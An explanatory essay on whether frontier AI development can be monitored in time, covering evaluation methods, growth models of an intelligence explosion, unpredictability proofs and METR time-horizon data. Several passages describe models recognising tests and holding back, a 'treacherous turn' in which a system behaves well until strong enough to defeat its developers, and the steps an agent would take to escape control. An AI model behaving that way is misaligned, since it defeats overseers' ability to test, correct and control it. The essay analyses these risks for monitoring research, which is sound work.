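# Can AGI development be monitored closely enough to anticipate what advanced systems will do?

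## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled humans, though definitions vary. Companies are trying to build it by developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Monitoring here means everything developers, governments and outside researchers do to track these models, including testing them, measuring their progress, reading records of their use and forecasting what the next ones will be able to do. Its purpose is to give people enough notice to act before a system does serious harm.

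Some researchers doubt that AGI development can be monitored closely enough to anticipate what advanced systems will do. They argue that development is fast and largely hidden from outsiders, that systems that learn from most of what humans have written are hard to predict, and that competition makes it hard for any developer to slow down and look. They conclude that nobody will observe an advanced system for long enough to know what it will do before the answer matters. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a version of the argument that concerns only timing. Its page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* holds that nobody can date the arrival of dangerous AI, and that quite possibly nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act together.

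The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. A fast-moving field also produces more models to study, and a product with millions of users generates more observations in a day than a test team could in months. The premise about human text is also open to dispute. A system that learned from people may behave in ways they find familiar, but it may also reproduce any conduct people have described, including fraud and sabotage. Which conduct it reproduces may depend on details that no tester thought to vary. The argument lacks a comparison between the time observers need and the time they have. It also tends to blur the difference between how capable systems are becoming and what they will do. Most evidence of rapid progress concerns capability.

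### How developers make a frontier model, and who can watch

Work on a frontier model begins with pre-training. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of each passage in a vast body of mostly human text. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. A run takes weeks or months. Developers don't program the resulting skills by hand, and no one can yet identify more than some of them by examining the numbers. Engineers inside the company can watch the error fall and compare it with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates prediction error to a model's size, data and computing power, while outsiders can at most see the data centre.

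Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, on ratings that people or other models give to its replies, and on tasks such as programming where software can check the result. This stage shapes much of the model's behavior, such as when it refuses, how far it goes to finish a job, and whether it admits a mistake. Gains in capability also come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's assessment by an international group of scientists. This makes outside monitoring harder, because companies disclose little about their post-training and can redo it much faster than a pre-training run, so earlier findings about a model may not hold for its current version.

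Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and they take place during and after training. The developer's staff can test intermediate versions, remove the safeguards and sometimes inspect the network's internal workings. Outside testers, including government institutes, usually get a nearly finished model for a limited period, on terms the company has agreed to. Everyone else relies on the summary the company publishes.

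A company may then begin internal deployment, which means using the model within the company, often before releasing it and sometimes without ever releasing it. Employees may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The difference between what the developer and outsiders can see is greatest at this stage, because the developer can log everything while an outsider may not know that the model exists. An unreleased model can also cause harm if it runs as an agent with network access.

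Releasing a model narrows the gap between what the company and outsiders know about it, because users find things that testers missed and independent researchers can run their own experiments. Still, only the company can see all the traffic, since each user sees just their own exchanges. If the company instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, outsiders can study it freely, but the company can no longer see how people use it or withdraw it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. Monitoring helps only if somebody can still act on what it finds.

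### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, or when someone makes it try. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation, whatever else it could do. For example, an accountant who knows how to hide a theft has that capability, but testing her skills would not show whether she has a propensity to steal.

Testers measure capability by setting hard tasks, allowing many attempts and counting successes. One clear success shows that the model can do the task. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed with better tools or instructions, but testers can keep trying those. Propensity is the rate at which a model behaves a certain way across situations, so no single trial can settle it, and the situations that matter most may be rare or impossible to stage. Suppose a model does something destructive once in 100,000 tasks. A tester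 who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing. If the public then gives the model ten million tasks a day, it will do something destructive about a hundred times a day.

Even that sum assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model treats the two alike. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, undermines the second assumption, since good conduct under test may then reflect the test. (It can depress a capability score as well, if the model holds back.)

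Capability tests can rule out some behavior. A model that cannot write working attack code will not break into a server by that route, whatever its propensities. While capabilities are low, capability tests can therefore substitute for propensity tests, but this stops working as models improve. Even an accurate trend line showing that skill doubles every few months doesn't show what a model will do with the skill, though it helps people judge when that question has become urgent.

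### Detecting, interpreting and responding in time

Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of a capability or behaviour and the point at which it can do serious harm. Monitoring is close enough only if

*time to detect + time to interpret + time to respond < warning time.*

Detection here is the time between a sign becoming detectable and someone noticing it. Interpretation then lasts until the people with authority accept what the sign means, and response lasts until their countermeasure takes effect. Rapid development shortens the time available for all three stages. Secrecy lengthens detection, unpredictable systems lengthen interpretation, and competition lengthens response because each developer has a reason to let another stop first.

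The history of the painkiller rofecoxib shows how these terms differ. Merck began selling it in the United States in 1999 as Vioxx. A large trial then compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results in June 2000. About 0.5 per cent of the rofecoxib group and 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group had heart attacks, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, a study that reconstructs the episode. With roughly 4,000 patients on each drug, that is some 20 heart attacks against 4. A trial a tenth of the size would have produced perhaps two against none or one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

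A possible heart risk had been detected, though only after the drug was on sale, and the delay came from interpreting the results. The trial had no placebo group, and its results also fitted the investigators' assumption that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* relates that the FDA, which had approved the drug on 20 May 1999, prepared two reports on possible heart risks in February 2001 but asked Merck only for precautions on the label, not for the further safety testing that outside scientists urged. The label warnings were added in April 2002. In September 2004, a trial with a placebo group produced much clearer evidence. It followed 2,586 patients, treated for 18 months, and *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 thrombotic events (dangerous blood clots)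 on rofecoxib against 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month, four years and three months after the first results had reached the regulator.

By the inequality, monitoring failed because the warning time had run out before anyone saw the sign. It was still useful, because the drug injured people one at a time and the maker could take it off the market, so every month saved would have spared some patients. Some AI harms are like this, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Others might not be, such as a system that permanently escapes its developer's control, so monitoring that is adequate for one kind of harm can be useless for another.

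### Origins of the argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), discussed programs that played checkers. These programs adjusted their strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would do so too late, long after the machine had finished its task.

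Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not learn in time when to press it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into it is the one they want. They would need to know the machine's propensities in advance, and he saw why that might be hard. Designers would have to train a machine for nuclear war on war games instead of real nuclear wars, and it might learn to win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

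Wiener was writing mainly about machines that operate faster than people react. The current argument is also about how fast developers produce new machines, and intelligence-explosion theory adds machines that speed up their own development.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, treated the control of technology as a policy problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of them and are able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold together. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered the motor car but could not have foreseen its effect on the air, and by the time the effects were plain, decades later, change had become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct cheaply,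 which requires, among other things, discovering mistakes quickly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite this dilemma but neglect much of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open.

Croy's own objection to this advice is that it requires the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Deciding how much to spend on catching errors requires some idea of how frequent and severe they will be. The same objection applies to the inequality above, because warning time also has to be forecast. A regulator can't tell whether a three-month review is quick enough if she doesn't know whether she will have two years or two weeks.

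The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points to decades of success with pollution, aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power. New technologies often do harm in ways regulators already understand, such as through known pollutants. With nuclear reactors, redundant safety systems and a small number of technically competent operators made up for poor knowledge of rare accidents. According to the article, control is harder when the mechanism of harm is newly identified, the risk depends heavily on how people respond, or the technology is diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to be one of the hard cases, though it resembles nuclear power in that only a small number of companies can train a frontier model.

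In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky distinguishes seeing a sign of AGI from agreeing that it is one. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI and announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react. In follow-up work, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when beside two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone know that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so people can leave without looking foolish. He argues that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute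 and that no such alarm will sound.

Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which the people best placed to know misjudged their own field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky picked these cases for their outcome, and he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. The cases are enough for his purpose, which is to show that a confident prediction that a technology is far off is weak evidence, but they do not show that every sign must stay ambiguous until the technology arrives.

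One reader replied under Yudkowsky's essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so perhaps institutions could pick a somewhat arbitrary milestone in advance and rehearse their response to it. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose choosing milestones by asking experts to name steps toward some transformative event and map which steps depend on which, then watching the few that many others depend on. If developers and governments agreed beforehand on what they must do when such a milestone was reached, they could spend far less time interpreting it. Nobody would yet know how much warning a given milestone gives, which was Yudkowsky's point about computers beating people at Go. The milestones Cremer and Whittlestone propose are also advances in research and capability, so even if they were reliable, finding out how a system behaves would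 require other methods.

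## Arguments from theory: too little time, and limits on prediction

Theorists have given two reasons to expect monitoring to fall short. The first is that AI systems able to improve AI could make warning times too short for any institution to react. The second is that people cannot predict the behavior of a system more intelligent than they are, however long they watch it. Answering one argument does not answer the other, because a system might improve slowly and still surprise its developers, or improve very fast and behave as they expected.

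### The intelligence explosion

The speed argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

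In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ran out in 2023, before any such machine existed. The speed he expected after that point is what matters most for monitoring. He thought that once a greater intelligence was driving progress, it would create still more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals.

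Each improvement might be so much harder than the last that the process slows to a halt, and neither man explained why this would not happen. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, allowed for this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power (the skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to being improved). An explosion requires the effort to grow faster than the resistance. Bostrom was unsure how long the step from human-level to superintelligent AI would take, but he found days or weeks plausible.

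*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers together, provided each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. The loop does not need a single program that rewrites its own code. The paper adds that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that such a process is under way.

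### A growth model of software feedback

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put Bostrom's ratio in a form that people can estimate. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Earlier sceptics had objected that nobody can build chip factories in a month, so Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and only software improved. Software here includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

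The model borrows from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the level of software and *R* the research effort. Then

*growth rate of A = k × A^(−β) × R^λ*

where *k* is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is larger than β, each doubling is quicker than the one before.

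If λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and the first doubling takes 4 months, each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 87 per cent, of the time of the one before. The first five take 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.3 months, about 15.5 months in all, compared with 20 at a constant pace. If nothing stopped the process, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 31 months. This is an explosion in the mathematical sense, and no physical system could follow the curve to its end.

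The example leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes it, treating research effort as a blend of thinking and experimental computing power, in which thinking has weight α. Since computing power is fixed, only the thinking grows with *A*, and the factor between doublings becomes 2^(β−λα). The paper sets α at 0.5, which is enough to reverse the example's result.

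| λ | β | α | Each doubling, relative to the last | Five doublings, if the first takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.87 | 15.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 23.1 months |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 18.7 months |

The last row has the median values that Davidson and Houlden chose. With those values, progress accelerates only slightly, and a modest change to any of the three numbers would make it slow down instead.

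Davidson and Houlden's evidence isn't precise enough to settle whether progress would accelerate. That depends on the return to research, *r* (defined as λα/β), which is the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1. They began with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also yields more capable models, then raised it to 4 to account for post-training improvements. They lowered it to 3 because experimental computing power would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer get easy gains from ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before AI took over the research. Any one of these steps could be wrong by more than 0.2, the margin by which the final estimate exceeds 1. They therefore let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a roughly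 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first.

They also had to guess how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated that a human brain learns what an expert knows with about a ten-thousandth of the computation they assumed for training the first fully automated researcher. They then allowed for gains beyond the brain from better data and better learning algorithms, and estimated that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates before reaching the limit. They describe much of this as guesswork.

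The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Over many runs with different values, they found about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

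Most of the compression in the median case comes from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, a year would contain eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so that would be four years of overall progress, already more than three. Even if the feedback loop fizzles out, someone arguing that observers would have enough time would therefore still have to show that the initial jump is small. There is little evidence about its size. One of the surveys behind the estimate had five respondents, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times.

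Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would mean a doubling about every 11 days. By the time a regulator finished a three-month review of a model, software would have doubled eight times, and the company would be the equivalent of a year of overall progress ahead of that model.

However, the forecast assumes no pauses for people to understand what is happening, make the systems safe or assess legal risk. It describes how fast a company could go if it never waited for its own monitors, so using it as proof that monitoring must fail would assume the conclusion. It does show that a review would probably have to hold up the work to be useful. Eth and Davidson recommend preparing as much as possible in advance. They also note that regulators who track only computing power would miss a software explosion, and that somebody would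 have to follow the companies' research and evaluate the most powerful systems they use internally.

### Reasons to expect a slower course

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the economy quickly but continuously. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argues that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. He made the claim testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

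On this view, people would see a lot of powerful AI before the most dangerous kind arrived, which would make Yudkowsky's problem of a missing fire alarm less serious. But the final stretch could still be fast under Christiano's prediction. Four years of upheaval followed by one year of much greater upheaval would be continuous, and could still happen too quickly for a legislature to respond. One company's AI could also improve suddenly while the world's economy changed continuously, if the company kept its best system to itself.

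In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption will spread AI's effects over decades, and that societies will be able to learn from failures along the way. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because firms have to change how they work. Factories, for example, had to be redesigned before electric motors brought much benefit, and that took decades. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine.

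The history of slow adoption is good evidence about hospitals and factories, but weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it, without having to persuade customers or satisfy regulators. Slow adoption adds warning time if the danger comes from widespread use, but if it comes from a system inside the company that built it, slow adoption elsewhere may just mean that fewer people notice.

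Other objections concern the research itself. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that the need for computing power to run experiments cuts the return to research by about two-thirds, to below 1. They treat this estimate as provisional and propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to see what difference the budgets make. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to their own development, but he thinks that adding more agents and computing power brings increasing repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

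### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists and AI researchers made the fullest attempt to settle this with data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from ordinary feedback to complete automation. They ask instead whether AI progress could reach a "self-sustaining acceleration", one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips.

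They reply to Good that fully automating AI research would not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Even if a machine can design a better machine, each new improvement may be so much harder than the last that progress slows. In farming, semiconductors and other established industries, steady progress has required ever more researchers.

The condition they derive is a product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if

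*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.*

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, meaning that 1 per cent more research effort yields 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to this index. For the loop to return the original 1 per cent of effort, each point of capability must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

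They had almost no direct evidence on that last figure, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. Studies of AI's effect on engineers at the time had not established any gain. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same span. The engineers also very probably overstated their gains, so the true figure may be well below 9 per cent.

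Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it seems to be strengthening. The first conclusion is less secure than the gap between their 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold suggests. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a figure from a 2024 study of pre-training, but their own survey of the evidence includes a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all improvements together. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below their 9 per cent estimate. However, research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside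 the companies can tell what the net effect of these corrections is.

Some of the missing figures are ordinary business data, such as how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public information on this spending, and they list it among the things that companies could measure and publish. If companies disclosed a few such totals, observers could monitor the loop's strength. This would give earlier notice than benchmark scores, because the loop's strength affects how fast the next scores will rise. Anthropic has published some internal evidence, in *When AI builds itself*, that AI is speeding up its work, and it judges that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

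An observer who sees only release dates and scores could tell that progress is getting faster, but not whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, improvements can arrive more quickly even when each takes more work than the last, because more researchers work in parallel or share their results better. The paper counts a system as having improved its own improvement only if it helps to produce a successor that can make the next comparable gain with less work, or a larger gain with the same resources.

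Even a strong feedback loop may stall if AI can improve only part of the process. For example, if training needs two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of the research than others and some parts are already near their limits. They also think AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, without getting much better at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. Economic statistics would then show little of the progress inside AI companies.

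In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, two of the paper's co-authors reviewed the possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The speed argument, then, establishes a very wide range of possible warning times. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises an earlier model of Davidson's, which estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law would have enough time at the median and far too little at the fast end. Theory gives it a strong reason to respond faster, but doesn't show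 that the effort would be futile.

### Can anyone predict a more intelligent system?

The argument from unpredictability would apply even if development took a century. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know those goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than she is.

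The proof works only for a predictor who must foresee everything by her own reasoning. Someone with a copy of the system could run it on the same problem and read off the answer without being any cleverer. Evaluators do roughly this, though the test problem may differ from the real one. The claim also concerns specific actions. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move, or she would play as well as it does, but she can be sure that it will beat her and that it will not move a rook diagonally. Yampolskiy accepts that people can sometimes predict the outcome a system will reach without predicting its steps. Those coarser forecasts are the ones that matter for monitoring. A company needs to know whether its agent will copy itself to an outside server, but it doesn't need to know every line of code the agent will write.

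The impossibility argument also draws on the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953 to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. He showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

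A simple case shows how such proofs work. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it will ever delete a certain file. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that first simulates *P*, without letting it touch the file, and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if *P* stops, so the checker would determine whether *P* stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. The same reasoning applies if we replace "delete a certain file" with "harm a person", however we define harm.

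Rice's theorem is sound, but it concerns a single checker for all possible programs, including programs built to defeat it. No developer needs such a checker, because a developer has to assess only one system and may choose to build one that is easier to assess. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have proved important properties of some, including the core of an operating system.

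Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run for ever with unlimited memory. A language model does a fixed amount of computation to produce each fragment of text, and an agent built from one runs on a finite machine for a limited time. Questions about its behaviour are therefore decidable in principle, because a tester could try every input and see what happens. But if a prompt is 1,000 fragments long and each fragment can be any of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible prompts, so exhaustive testing is impractical even where Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

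### From imperfect prediction to failed monitoring

At most, both arguments rule out certainty. Showing that advanced systems cannot be monitored well enough also requires saying what "well enough" means. Monitorability is a matter of degree, with at least three measures: the proportion of harmful acts that the monitor misses, the rate of false alarms, and how much warning it gives. Undecidability results rule out a monitor with no misses and no false alarms for every possible program, but they don't settle whether a monitor could catch 99 per cent of one system's harmful acts a week in advance.

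A motor insurer can't tell which of its customers will crash this year, but it can forecast the number of crashes closely enough to stay in business. Statistical prediction also works for AI harms that are frequent and individually limited. If testers run 30,000 representative tasks and see no failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That may be enough when a failure means a wrong invoice.

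Testing alone is not enough when even one failure is unacceptable. Suppose that a system performs ten million tasks a day, and that its developer wants the chance of any catastrophe in a year to be below 1 per cent. The failure rate must then be below about 3 in a trillion. To be 95 per cent confident of that from tests alone, testers would need to see no failures in about a trillion representative tasks, which is as many as the system performs in 300 years. This argument does not depend on undecidability or on the system being more intelligent than its testers.

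The impossibility argument therefore needs an empirical premise as well as a mathematical one. Some failures must be rare enough to escape testing, catastrophic when they occur, and irreversible. The most direct defense of this premise comes from Yudkowsky, who argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must succeed on the first critical try, because a system powerful enough to kill everyone leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. Bostrom had already described a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*, in which a system with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise correct it, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. If this is possible, clean tests lack even the modest statistical value described in the previous paragraph, because they take place while the system has a reason to behave well.

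But the premise is still not quite enough, because the calculation treats a catastrophe as a single event without warning, and many accidents have precursors that are far more common than the accident. To escape its developer's control, an agent must first find a weakness, obtain credentials and move data, and a monitor watching it work could interrupt it at any of these steps. Testers can also search for the conditions that provoke a failure instead of waiting for it to happen by chance, which can make a one-in-a-trillion event common enough to study. Both methods require knowing roughly what to look for.

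If capabilities grow gradually, as Christiano argues, some system will probably attempt a treacherous turn before it is able to carry one out, because judging when it can defeat its developers is itself a difficult skill. Developers would then have a failed attempt to study. Yudkowsky's side replies, with good reason, that developers would train the visible misbehaviour out of the next model and might only teach it to wait longer. Whether this happens depends on how training shapes behaviour and how well tests have predicted it, and no theorem can establish that in advance.

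## Public measurements and forecasts of the pace

Outsiders can follow two long-running measures of AI capability. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on dozens of tests into one number. Both show how fast capability has grown, and comparing them with earlier forecasts shows whether the people watching most closely predicted that growth. Neither can show whether a system would hide its intentions until it was powerful enough to act on them.

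### How METR measures a time horizon

METR combined three sets of software engineering and research tasks because no single test suits both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and a model that writes complex programs. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the shortest tasks are 66 small steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks.

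Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. Where it has no such timings, it estimates the length. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and a program checks the results. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent.

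When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A curve through those two points has a *b* of about 0.56 and gives GPT-5 an 89 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 17 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour one. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the level of difficulty at which the model fails half the time on tasks from METR's collection. It doesn't mean that the model runs for two hours, or that it can do half of what an office worker does in two hours.

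The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon is doubling at a constant rate. The table gives some of METR's values on the newer set of tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are those METR researcher Cotra (2026) cites in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
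|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

### Why the published doubling times differ

METR calculated from its January data that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates imply growth of roughly 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, a model would manage a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours, in January 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2028 at the slowest.

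Some of the difference is a real change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimates recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, usually on tasks with checkable answers) uses a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Presumably companies could then no longer expand it so quickly.

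The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. With its older set of 170 tasks, METR had found that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper although no model had changed. METR considers the new set better but thinks its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different. METR also re-measured only 14 of the original 33 models, so a trend line that starts in 2024 is based on few data points.

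Later readings, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, give about four months. A rough check on METR's own table agrees with them. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, which is one doubling every 3.7 months. (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, but METR's figure in March 2025 was seven months.)

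Equal multiples on this scale may not be equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in 2024, when leading models were passing through that range, may reflect this pattern in the tasks rather than faster gains in ability. This can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that growth took place above 30 minutes, where Fithian found the relationship close to linear.

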